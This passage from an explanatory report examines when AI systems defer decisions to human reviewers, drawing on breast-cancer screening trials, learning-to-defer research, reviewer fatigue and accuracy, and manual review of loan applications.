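| GEMINI | Partly simulated, 10,889 women | One, if that reader and the AI both judge it normal | Up to −31% | +10% | −1% |
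| AITIC | Paired, 31,301 women | None | −64% | +15% | +15% |

The changes in recalls for PRAIM and MASAI are small enough to be due to chance. The rows also can't be used to rank the rules, because the software, the women and the usual recall rates all differed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average for MASAI and two other trials, but advises readers not to use it because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

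### Why reading follows risk

The screening rules direct the most attention to the highest scores, which suits a rare and serious disease. An exam board that second-marks scripts near a boundary, by contrast, does not re-mark the best or worst ones.

If missing a cancer does as much harm as 50 unnecessary recalls, then by the formula given earlier, a programme should recall a woman once her probability of cancer passes 1/51, or about 2%. In AITIC, the two strategies together found cancer in about 0.06% of the low-score scans and 2% of the others. Nearly all scans are therefore far below the threshold, and the scans close to it are among the high scores. For most of the scale, ordering scans by risk puts them in the same order as ordering them by closeness to the threshold.

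The two orders differ at the highest scores. A rule based only on closeness would stop sending scans to radiologists once the score was high enough and recall those women automatically. MASAI suggests that would be a mistake, because radiologists still have much to decide at very high scores. The trial's radiologists had instructions to recall women with the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive, and they recalled only 38.9% of them. Automatic recall would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 recalled in the AI-supported group.

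Some researchers have nevertheless tested a true review band, which Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) call decision referral in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. In a simulation on 114,421 Danish scans, the band ran from 5 to 9.989 on the 10-point scale, so only scans scoring above 9.989 were recalled automatically. Compared with double reading, cancer detection fell from 6.91 to 6.81 per 1,000 and recalls fell from 2.53% to 2.06%.

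The argument against having radiologists read the lowest-scoring scans is that it takes too much time. In AITIC, ordinary double reading of the low-score scans took 39,834 readings and found 11 cancers on scans that the AI strategy would have left unread, or one per 3,600 readings. The AI strategy found one cancer per 100 readings of the other scans. De Vries and colleagues put an average reading at 59 seconds, so finding each cancer took radiologists about 60 hours in the low-score group and less than two in the other group. Those 60 hours might still be worthwhile in a programme with enough radiologists, but perhaps not in one with a long queue of women waiting for diagnosis.

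Selective risk, the error rate among cases the model decides alone, is a poor guide here because cancer is rare. In AITIC it was about 0.06%, counting only the known cancers, but a system that called every scan normal would have been wrong about only 0.8% of the women. The share of all known cancers that fell in the unread group is more informative. It was 11 out of 252, or 4.4%.

### When the scores shift

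All these rules use fixed cut-offs, but the share of scans above a cut-off can change. The MASAI software was meant to give about a tenth of scans a score of 10, but only 7.2% got one. The shift was much larger in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's system as a replacement for the second reader in the National Health Service (NHS).

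On old scans from 115,973 women, the AI found more cancers than the first human reader and recalled slightly more women (6.5% against 5.5%). Kelly and colleagues calculated that using it as the second reader would cut total reading time by 32%. Radiologists would do 46% fewer readings before arbitration but 60% more during it, because they would have to settle every disagreement between the AI and the first reader.

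The team then ran the AI on new scans at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, two to three times as many as the first reader. After about two weeks, the team raised the threshold. The AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the first reader at both services. The team had aimed to keep the AI's rate within two percentage points of the first reader's, but at the second service it was still well above that range.

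The original threshold came from scans taken about eight years earlier. Since then, some sites had switched to a newer X-ray machine. In the old data, the AI had already recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the newer machine, compared with 6.3% on the older one. Human readers had also become more selective, and the mix of women had changed. The AI still ranked scans about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods, so the threshold needed changing more than the model did. An AI can keep ranking scans accurately and still flag more of them than people can review.

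Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate as their warning sign because they did not yet know which women had cancer. This works when a system starts scoring scans too high. If the scores drifted down instead, more scans would go unread in a programme like AITIC's, and managers could see the resulting fall in recalls and workload as an improvement.

### Interval cancers arrive late

When nobody reads a scan, the woman gets a normal result and has no further tests. If she has cancer, doctors find it only when she develops a symptom, such as a lump, or at her next screening, up to two years later in Sweden and three in the UK. The same is true when radiologists read a scan and miss the cancer, but if nobody reads the scan, there is no chance of catching the cancer earlier.

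Interval cancers are an imperfect count of these misses. Some grow so fast that they weren't visible on the earlier scan. Missed cancers that grow slowly may cause no symptoms before the next screening finds them, so they aren't counted as interval cancers. In the NHS data, Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and recorded 876 cancers found at the original screening, 336 interval cancers and 789 found at the next screening. Counting only interval cancers would therefore leave out most of the cancers found after the original screening. On the original scans, the AI had flagged a quarter of each of the two later groups and marked the exact location in more than half of those cases.

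The AI's performance on interval cancers can also differ from its performance on the cancers that radiologists find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two releases of a commercial system on Norwegian data. The newer release gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. A programme that judged the update only by the cancers its radiologists had found would have overestimated its benefit, because the update was no better at catching the cancers they had missed.

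AITIC's paired design is useful for counting cancers in unread scans, but it can't show whether one strategy leads to more interval cancers than the other. Women were treated if either strategy led to a diagnosis, so a cancer missed by only one strategy could not become an interval cancer. Comparing interval cancers requires separate and very large groups of women. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase, and its two groups had only about 175 interval cancers between them. At the same rate, a programme that screens 50,000 women a year would expect about 85 interval cancers, and that number could easily vary by 20 from one year to the next by chance.

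The evidence is also old by the time it is published. The last woman joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out just over three years later. Software changes faster than that, as in PRAIM, where the manufacturer updated its AI models three times in 20 months. Reading a random sample of low-score scans would give some warning sooner, though cancer is so rare among them that the sample would have to be large.

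England began a £10 million trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening in November 2026, and nearly 700,000 women are due to take part over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Complete interval cancer figures for the last women to join will not be available until about 2032, because England screens women every three years.

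## Deferring to reviewers who can be wrong, busy or influenced

Selective prediction sends people the cases that are hard for the model, but these may be just as hard for the reviewer. Learning-to-defer methods also estimate how well the reviewer would do, and hand over a case only if the reviewer is likely to do better than the model.

Suppose a moderation model has 60% confidence in its judgment of a sarcastic post, and moderators judge such posts correctly 55% of the time. The model should decide, despite its low confidence. If it has 85% confidence in its judgment of a post in a regional dialect, but moderators who speak the dialect are right 97% of the time, one of them should decide. A rule that sent posts to moderators whenever the model's confidence was below 80% would do the opposite in both cases.

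### How a system learns when to defer

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the approach to a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who showed that a system that accounts for an expert's strengths and biases can be more accurate and fairer than one that abstains by a fixed rule. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag published the first training method proven to optimize the right objective.

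The goal is to minimise final errors, whether the model or the reviewer decides. The ideal rule is to defer a case whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Training can't minimise the number of errors directly, because small changes to a model usually leave that number unchanged, so they don't show which way to adjust the model. Mozannar and Sontag train the model to minimise a smooth measure instead. In their method, a model that sorts images into ten classes gets an eleventh output, "defer". For each training image, the method raises the score of the correct class, and it also raises the score for "defer" if the expert labelled that image correctly. The trained model then chooses the output with the highest score. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the smooth measure also minimises the number of final errors.

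The early methods allowed for only one expert, and their estimates of that expert's accuracy were often badly calibrated. Some also relied on the expert so heavily that the model itself learned too little. Mou and colleagues list fixes from 2022 and 2023 for all three problems.

Training also needs past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. With several experts, the usual methods need every expert's answer on every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer answers. For each training case, it picks one expert at random, then decides whether to ask that expert. It is more likely to ask when the deferral rules that still fit the data disagree about that expert. In the paper's experiments, this method matched the accuracy of the usual training with fewer than 40% of the queries.

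### The price of review and the reviewer's mistakes

Counting errors treats all errors as equally bad and reviews as free. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, set out a rule that drops both assumptions. If the model decides a case, the expected cost is

r × c_err

where r is the chance that the decision is wrong and c_err is the cost of that mistake, which is c_FP for a flagged case and c_FN for a case left alone. If a reviewer decides, the expected cost is

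c_h + (1 − a) × [p × c_FN + (1 − p) × c_FP]

Here c_h is the cost of a review, a is the reviewer's accuracy and p is the probability that the case is positive. The part in square brackets is the average cost of a reviewer's mistake, which is a false negative if the case is positive and a false positive if it isn't. The system should defer when the first cost is higher than the second. The rule assumes that p is calibrated and that the reviewer is equally accurate on positive and negative cases. It also assumes that the reviewer's answer replaces the model's, whereas boundary regret assumes that the system combines the two.

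Yu and colleagues tested the rule on a model that uses weather and river-flow data to estimate the probability that the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. The model classifies a day as warm if this probability is above 0.5. They set illustrative costs of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. The table applies the rule to five invented days and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time.

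| Probability that the river is warm | Model's decision | Expected cost if the model decides | Expected cost if the reviewer decides | Expected saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Cool | 30.00 | 4.21 | 25.79 |
| 0.05 | Cool | 5.00 | 1.79 | 3.21 |
| 0.01 | Cool | 1.00 | 1.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.60 | Warm | 1.20 | 7.12 | −5.92 |
| 0.90 | Warm | 0.30 | 10.03 | −9.73 |

A reviewer with time for only one day should review the day at 0.30, and one with time for two should also review the day at 0.05. Reviewing any third day would raise the expected cost. Yu and colleagues prove that the same procedure is best for any budget of k cases. The system ranks cases by expected saving and defers the top k, stopping early if no remaining case has an expected saving. Each extra review therefore saves no more than the one before. The proof assumes that reviewing one case does not change the saving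 from reviewing another.

Deferring to an imperfect reviewer can raise the expected cost, as it does for the day at 0.60. The model calls this day warm, and a mistake would cost 3, so the expected cost without review is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. A perfect reviewer would cost 1 and save 0.2. But a reviewer who is right 90% of the time will call a tenth of the warm days cool, at a cost of 100 each, and a tenth of the cool days warm, at a cost of 3 each. The expected cost rises to 1 + 0.1 × (60 + 1.2) = 7.12, about six times the cost without review. A reviewer would have to be right about 99.7% of the time to be worth consulting here. Yet a team that reviewed the cases closest to the model's threshold of 0.5 would start with this day, because it is the closest of the five.

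The large saving at 0.30 is also misleading, because it comes mainly from a badly placed threshold. With these costs, the model should call a day warm at any probability above 3/103, or about 3%. It would then call the 0.30 day warm at an expected cost of 2.1, compared with 4.21 for review.

The full test, on 1,208 days, followed the same pattern. With the threshold at 0.5 and no review, the model's mistakes cost about 2.6 per day. Moving the threshold to reflect the costs cut this to 0.596, still without review. Yu and colleagues' system kept the threshold at 0.5, used six kinds of warning sign to estimate the risk of error, and sent 44% of days to a perfect simulated reviewer, which reduced the cost only to 0.567. A simpler rule based on the model's confidence reduced it to 0.416 with 31% of days reviewed, although it was slightly worse at ranking the days by risk of error. A team should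 therefore set its threshold by cost before adding human review.

When a miss cost only 5, deferring to a perfect reviewer raised the average daily cost from 0.268 to 0.275. If the estimated risks were exact, the deferral rule could not do worse on average than no review, so the rise must be due to errors in those estimates or to chance.

### How accurate a reviewer has to be

Deferring cases to a reviewer improves overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. In the river test, the model was right on 93.05% of the days that Yu and colleagues' system deferred. Simulated reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy from 92.7% to 93.6%, while those who were right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%.

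The deferred days were slightly easier for the model than average. The system selected days when a mistake would be serious, and the model was probably right to classify many of these as cool. A team can't assume that its model does badly on the cases it defers, so it needs to measure how well both the model and the reviewers do on them.

Deferring to weak reviewers does less harm when the system accounts for their error rate. With reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, the cost was 1.994 per day if the system assumed they were perfect and 1.563 if it used their true accuracy. Both were far above the 0.596 that the model achieved alone with a better threshold.

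Yu and colleagues also applied the model to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A check for unfamiliar data flagged every day at every station, so the system sent everything to reviewers. That is reasonable when a model is failing, but it requires enough reviewers to handle every case. When the team limited reviews to a fixed share of days, no way of ranking the days was consistently best.

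### Workload limits and waiting time

A simple ranking by expected saving treats reviewers as interchangeable, but they differ in skill and each can handle only so many cases. Suppose reviewer A is right 95% of the time on both card and insurance fraud, while reviewer B is right 90% of the time on card fraud and 60% on insurance fraud. There is one case of each kind, and each reviewer has time for one. Giving A the card case and B the insurance case produces 1.55 correct decisions on average, while the reverse produces 1.85, so B should get the card case even though A is better at both. A 2024 method by Alves, Leitão and colleagues assigns cases in this way, with a separate workload limit for each reviewer.

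Deferred cases may also have to wait. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that answers a stream of questions and can send any of them to a queue for human experts. Each wrong answer, each deferral and each period a question waits carries a penalty. They assume that the experts are always right, and prove that the best policy is to defer a question when the model's accuracy at its level of confidence is below a threshold, which depends on how many questions are already waiting.

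For example, suppose a wrong answer costs $10, a review costs $1 and each minute of waiting costs $0.10. A reviewer takes two minutes per question. If the queue is empty, deferring costs $1.20, so it is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 12%. If 20 questions are waiting, a new one will take 42 minutes and cost $5.20, so deferring is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 52%. (The full calculation also counts the delay to questions that arrive later.) A fixed review band does not change with the length of the queue, so it keeps adding cases even when the queue is already too long.

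The system in this model starts with no estimate of the language model's accuracy at each level of confidence, and it receives the right answer only for questions it defers. If the model is right 80% of the time at some level, there is a 33% chance that the first five reviews will find no errors. A system that relied on the resulting estimate of 100% would stop deferring those questions and never get the answers needed to correct it. Saketos and colleagues' method instead uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, so it keeps deferring until there is good evidence that the model is accurate enough. They prove that the extra loss from having to learn these accuracies grows much more slowly than the number of questions. In tests on mathematics and medical questions, taking account of the queue made a large difference when the experts were slow and none when they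 could answer each question before the next arrived.

### AI judges that screen work before people see it

When people must approve all work before release, a company can add an AI judge to reject poor work before people review it. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can raise or lower the amount of finished work, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

Suppose AI workers produce 100 outputs an hour, of which 70 are good. The judge wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones and wrongly passes 20% of the bad ones, so it passes 63 good outputs and 6 bad ones and sends the other 31 back to be redone. If people can check only 69 outputs an hour, they would approve about 48 without the judge and 63 with it. But if they can check all 100, they would approve 70 without the judge and 63 with it, because the judge has sent seven good outputs back. Redoing those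 seven also takes time that the AI workers could have spent on new tasks. Lin and Zhang call this the rework trap.

They prove that the best use of the judge depends on which resource is scarcest. If the judge in this example can screen at most 80 outputs an hour, their formulas give these results.

| Outputs people can check per hour | Best use of the judge |
|---|---|
| Up to 55 | Screen everything |
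| 55 to 75 | Screen 80 and send the rest straight to people |
| 75 to 100 | Screen fewer, even though the judge has time to spare |
| 100 or more | Do not use it |

At 90, for instance, the judge should screen only 32 of the 100 outputs.

These results assume a constant backlog of tasks, that a redone output is as likely to be bad as the original, and that people catch every error. The last assumption makes the judge's lenient mistakes look fairly harmless, because someone always corrects them. If a company released whatever the judge passed, the 6 bad outputs would reach customers.

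When there are several kinds of task, which kind should get the judge's time can also depend on whether human reviewers or AI workers are scarce. A strict judge rejects a lot of good work but passes little bad work, so tasks with such a judge should have priority when human reviewers are scarce. When AI workers are scarce, tasks with a more lenient judge should come first because they create less rework.

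### Reviewers who tire

A reviewer's accuracy can fall below the model's during a single day. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study in which 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms with a specificity of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, equivalent to a rise from 173 to 283 false alarms per 1,000 healthy cases. Mou and colleagues also found that nine people who labelled simple photographs for a public dataset, and passed its attention checks, were at least 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first.

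Mou and colleagues therefore let the deferral rule change over time. One version learns a separate rule for each point in a session. Another uses a network with memory, which also takes in whether the reviewer's recent answers were right, when the system knows this. Both keep more cases for the model when the reviewer is doing badly.

On the photographs, they simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real people. The version with a memory raised the accuracy of the final decisions from 90.4% to 93.7% for the first, from 91.5% to 93.7% for the second and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. The gains were similar when the team replayed the people's real answers, although the smallest was too uncertain to treat as a real improvement. On chest X-rays, both versions raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 for a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. A hospital would probably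 see a smaller gain, because the team exaggerated the effect of tiredness to make the methods easier to compare.

Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of a session. Withholding all information about the reviewer's recent answers lowered accuracy on the photographs by at most 0.36 percentage points, though this information mattered more when the reviewer departed from the usual pattern. A team that knows its reviewers get worse after two hours could therefore gain a good deal from a timetable alone.

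The simulated reviewers' accuracy depended only on the time, although tired people may do worse mainly on difficult cases. Once a system has almost stopped deferring to a reviewer, it has too few of their decisions to detect when they have recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check. They also warn that managers could use records of reviewers' performance to monitor individual staff, and that handing more cases to the model reduces human oversight.

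### How people respond to AI advice

Reviewers often see the model's answer before they give their own. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured the effect of this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 1,501 people in the United States to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the team had calibrated against the known answers. Participants could search the web, while GPT-4o could not, and they earned more if they were accurate.

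With the AI's help, people were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had always followed it. But people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's estimate was 0.5, it was no better than a coin toss, while people were right 62% of the time. When its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they had followed it.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI's estimates had too little influence on people's answers because people were overconfident in what they had found or believed themselves. Distrust of the AI played little part, since people gave its estimates about the right weight. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true. People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 0.5.

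Agarwal and colleagues used these results to work out when a person should decide. For each AI estimate, they compared how often people were right after seeing it with how often the AI was right. They recommend letting the AI decide when its estimate is below 0.33 or above 0.69, and otherwise letting a person decide with the estimate in view. The edges of this review band come from people's measured performance.

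They then tested five policies on about 2,000 new participants. Times are averages over all statements and count the automated ones as zero.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI estimates | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the estimates | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
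| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without estimates | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see the estimates | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The recommended policy, in the last row, was the most accurate, beating the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. It took less than half as much human time as having people decide everything. But it was not significantly better than the policy that hid the AI's estimates, which took less time because people handled a slightly narrower band. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements well between people and the AI, and showing people an uncertain estimate added almost nothing. Even a statistical model that combined people's answers with the AI's estimates reached only 75.3%.

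The exact cut-offs will not apply to other tasks. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, the policy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and GPT-4o is well behind current models. The calibration matters most, because the team had already corrected the AI's probabilities and people had no chance to catch a systematically overconfident model. A company that automated the cases where its AI was confident, without such a correction, could do much worse.

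People may also react differently in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI advice reduced people's effort by nearly 40% and lowered overall accuracy. In their own experiment, showing the estimates reduced effort by only about a tenth on average. A team training a deferral system should therefore measure reviewers under their actual working conditions, including whether they see the model's answer.

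### Asking for one fact or judgement

So far the person has either made the whole decision or had no part in it. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) shows that this can waste information that the AI or the person has. Suppose the right treatment for a patient depends on two yes-or-no facts, one in the monitor data and one in the patient's spoken history. Each of the four combinations is equally likely and calls for a different treatment. The AI has only the monitor data and the doctor has only the history, so each can narrow the choice to two treatments and is right half the time. No deferral rule can do better than 50%, because whoever decides is missing a fact. If the AI asks the doctor for the missing fact, it can be right every time.

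Pugnana and colleagues' method trains one model to decide alone and another to decide with a person's input. Given a review budget, it selects the cases for human input where that input would most reduce the expected loss. They tested the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each checked for four conditions by at least three doctors. When the human input was a single verdict of healthy or not, the method worked no better than ordinary deferral. When the input was the share of doctors who had reported each condition, accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with deferral.

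That gain is of limited use to a team short of reviewers because it appeared when the system asked doctors about 90% of the images. The combination beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone only when the system asked about 95% or more. The richer input also required several doctors per image, so some of the benefit may have come from having more opinions.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the work more finely, splitting the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as clarity, originality and whether the evidence supports the claims. A language model scored all ten, and the system then chose a few to ask a human reviewer about. The aim was to predict the average score, on a scale of 1 to 10, that reviewers had given each of 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference.

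With GPT-5-mini's scores alone, the predictions were off by about 0.70 points on average. Adding human judgements on three aspects cut the error to 0.475, about the same as using human judgements on all ten aspects without the AI's scores (0.481). The best three were the strength of the evidence, originality and significance.

The method selects aspects on which human judgements affect the final score and can't be predicted from the AI's scores. Wide disagreement alone doesn't qualify an aspect. If an AI marks every paper's clarity two points too high, the reviewer's score can be predicted from the AI's, so there is no need to ask. When the team instead chose two aspects by how much they expected the AI and the reviewer to disagree, the average error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher.

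Another language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews, so no reviewer answered these questions. Those reviews came with the scores that the system was trying to predict. When Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still gave 89% to 94% of the improvement available from all ten. They do not claim that the method saves time, because a reviewer has to read most of the paper to judge even one aspect.

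The method also never selected a question about ethics. Only 2% to 4% of the old reviews mentioned ethics, so it hardly affected the predictions, although an ethical problem could be the most important thing about a particular paper. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which aspects a person must always check. Always checking ethics required one extra question per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

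## Credit: manual review of loan applications

A lender's model usually estimates the probability that an applicant will default (fail to repay as agreed). The lender automatically approves low-risk applicants and refuses high-risk ones. A human underwriter examines the applications in between and decides. A second look can identify a wrongly marked essay but not a wrong refusal, because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

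### Approve, refer or refuse

Two government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, buy mortgages from American lenders and supply software that assesses applications. The software's results include "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible" (Dreyfuss and Hoong, *Calibrated Coarsening*, 2025). Lenders still have to check the borrower's documents after an "Approve", and they are liable if they sell a loan that breaks the rules. Many credit card and car loan applications get a decision with little human involvement.

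Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender $1,000 and a default costs it $6,000. By the formula given earlier, the lender should refuse any applicant whose probability of default is above 1,000/7,000, or about 14%.

### What an underwriter can find out

Suppose a group of applicants has a 16% risk of default, just above that threshold, and the model relies on the income they stated. 80% of them stated it correctly and have a 10% risk, while the other 20% exaggerated it and have a 40% risk. An underwriter who asks for payslips can tell the two groups apart, so the lender can approve the accurate applicants, at an expected profit of $300 each, instead of refusing everyone. The check is worth an average of $240 per application, before subtracting its cost.

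Even a very experienced underwriter can't do this from the application form alone, unless the form contains a clue the model missed. Payslips don't always help either. If an applicant's estimated risk is 2%, and would rise only to 5% if the payslips showed an exaggerated income, the lender should approve the loan either way.

Field evidence mostly supports this emphasis on extra information. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much and at what interest rate. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. Officers added more profit when they recorded "soft" information, such as an explanation for a lawsuit or whether the borrower's family would help with repayments. They added less when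 they knew the borrower personally, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were unfamiliar with the borrower's industry.

On average, the officers' decisions earned less than the AI's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent, although the officers did better on 52% of loans. The comparison covers only approved loans, so it gives officers no credit for refusing a bad loan that the AI would have approved. The officers also reviewed applications that weren't close cases, since the AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. The company had brought officers back after a cap on interest rates led its AI to refuse too many applicants.

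People can also respond to events that are missing from a model's training data. In a study of car loans, Khoei found that automated underwriting got substantially worse relative to human underwriting during the pandemic, especially for higher-risk borrowers.

Lenders can automate some of the corrections that reviewers make. In *Managers versus Machines* (2022), bank managers often changed the risk ratings a scorecard had given commercial loans, but fairly simple algorithms could reproduce the managers' choices with over 95% accuracy. If underwriters always make the same correction, the lender can build it into the model so that they can spend their time on facts the model can't get.

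### Loan specialists without extra information

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested how reviewers perform when they have only general skill to offer. They recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each decided on 50 real applications, after 10 for practice, and earned 10 cents each time they approved a loan the borrower had repaid on time or denied one the borrower had not. The specialists saw a short version of each application, including income, time in the current job and credit scores. An AI model trained on 300,000 past applicants had all the same details and more.

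Each specialist reviewed 10 applications in each of five conditions. In one they saw no AI score, in another they saw the AI's probability of repayment, and in the other three they saw only whether that probability was above 30%, 50% or 70%.

| What the specialist saw from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The probability | 69.8% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
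| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's exact probability did not help reviewers significantly, but seeing only a yes or no, with the cutoff at 50%, raised their accuracy by 6 percentage points over having no AI and by 4 over seeing the exact probability. Reviewers also decided about 7% faster with the yes or no than with the exact probability.

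Less information helped because specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. Suppose the AI puts the chance of repayment at 58% and the specialist has a poor impression of the applicant. The specialist may lower the estimate to below 50% and deny the loan. The message "above 50%" covers everything up to 100%, so it is a stronger signal than 58% and more likely to persuade the specialist to approve. For an applicant at 95%, the message is a weaker signal than the number, but the specialist would probably approve anyway.

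This works only if the cut-off is set correctly. It was 50% here because the specialists earned the same for both kinds of correct decision. A lender that earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default would need a cut-off of about 86%.

The specialists' own judgement lowered accuracy in every condition compared with following the AI, so going by these results, a lender would do best not to use them. But they had no payslips, could not speak to applicants, and judged a random mix of applications instead of close cases. The experiment is therefore evidence against asking underwriters to review the same information the model has already used, but not against manual underwriting in general.

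### Random verification at LendingClub

The benefit of manual review is hard to measure in real lending because lenders usually choose which applicants to review. If they pick those who look risky, reviewed borrowers will default more often than others even if the review has no effect.

*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026), a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses data from 2007 to 2020 from LendingClub, a large American online lending platform. LendingClub used an algorithm to set each borrower's interest rate, and it randomly selected some borrowers for verification by a person even when they didn't need it. The study compares borrowers who had identical recorded credit profiles but differed in whether a person had verified them.

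Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The human adjustments also helped predict who would default, beyond what the AI's own rate predicted. Higher rates could themselves cause defaults by making loans harder to repay, so the team tested this using a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding as a separate source of changes in interest rates. They concluded that the adjustments mainly reflected risks the AI had missed.

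Woo and colleagues argue that people interpreted the same borrower information differently, not that they had extra information. They also argue that some of the increase may have been caution, since a reviewer may fear blame for a bad loan. Their account suggests that reviewers' skill can add something after all, at least to the algorithms LendingClub used in those years.

New facts may still have played a part. According to Harvard D3, the university's digital research institute, LendingClub staff contacted some applicants' employers to confirm their employment. The institute also cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification did not pass it, including people who never replied. Those borrowers have no repayment record, so the findings on default apply only to borrowers who passed.

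LendingClub has since begun to automate part of this work. McDonald (2025), in *LendingClub streamlines document verification to seconds with AI*, reported that the company was testing AI to check documents and expected it to add 9,000 loans a year.

### A second opinion near the cut-off

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) provides the best field evidence on review near a cut-off. It covers 75,000 mortgage applications at a European bank where loan officers needed a risk manager's approval for applications above a fixed risk threshold. Applicants just above and just below the threshold are almost equally risky, so any sharp difference in their default rates is probably due to the risk manager. The bank also moved the threshold during the study, which provided a second test. The risk manager's involvement cut default rates by more than half.

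Review may help mainly because loan officers prepare better cases when they expect a risk manager to examine them, rather than because the risk manager has more information or skill. In a 2014 talk, Berg compared the risk manager to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. The advocate knew no more than anyone else and candidates rarely failed, but people prepared better cases because he was there. Loan officers at the bank had an incentive to lend more, while risk managers had an incentive to avoid losses. If Berg is right, counting the decisions reviewers overturn would greatly understate the value of review.

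Loan officers may manipulate applications to pass a cut-off if no second person reviews them. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied officers who had an incentive to make more loans but no discretion over the score. They re-entered applicants' data until more applicants passed, and loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default. A lender should be suspicious of an application that passes by one point on the fifth attempt, and could use both the number of attempts and the margin to decide what to review.

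Reviewers who override an AI's recommendation need to be selective. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) interviews Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment with loan evaluators and an already accurate algorithm. When evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation, they did not disagree with it much more often, but they were better at spotting recommendations whose reasons didn't fit together. Their corrections reduced wrong refusals without significantly increasing bad approvals. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed too often.

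### Refused applicants leave no record

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and the lender refuses 300 of them. The last two columns show what would happen if everyone got the loan.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| 700 approved | 665 | 35 |
| 300 refused | 240 | 60 |

The lender can see only the first row. Its records show 35 bad approvals and no wrong refusals, whether the true number of wrong refusals is 240 or zero. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the lender's own decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label. According to a history of AI in finance by AI Engineer, the economist David Durand warned in 1941 that previously approved loans did not represent all applicants.

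Refusing the 300 as a group was sensible, because lending to all of them would have lost $120,000 at the earlier profit and loss figures. But suppose 100 of them are seasonal workers, whose irregular income the model wrongly treats as a sign of default risk, and only five of those would default. Lending to only those 100 would have earned $65,000. The mistaken refusals are confident errors if the model scores such applicants well above the threshold, and nothing in the lender's accounts would reveal them.

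Retraining the model doesn't fix this, because the new training data contain few or no seasonal workers. Manual review has the same problem, because underwriters eventually learn which loans went bad but never which rejected applicants would have repaid. As a result, they may become too strict with experience.

### Reject inference

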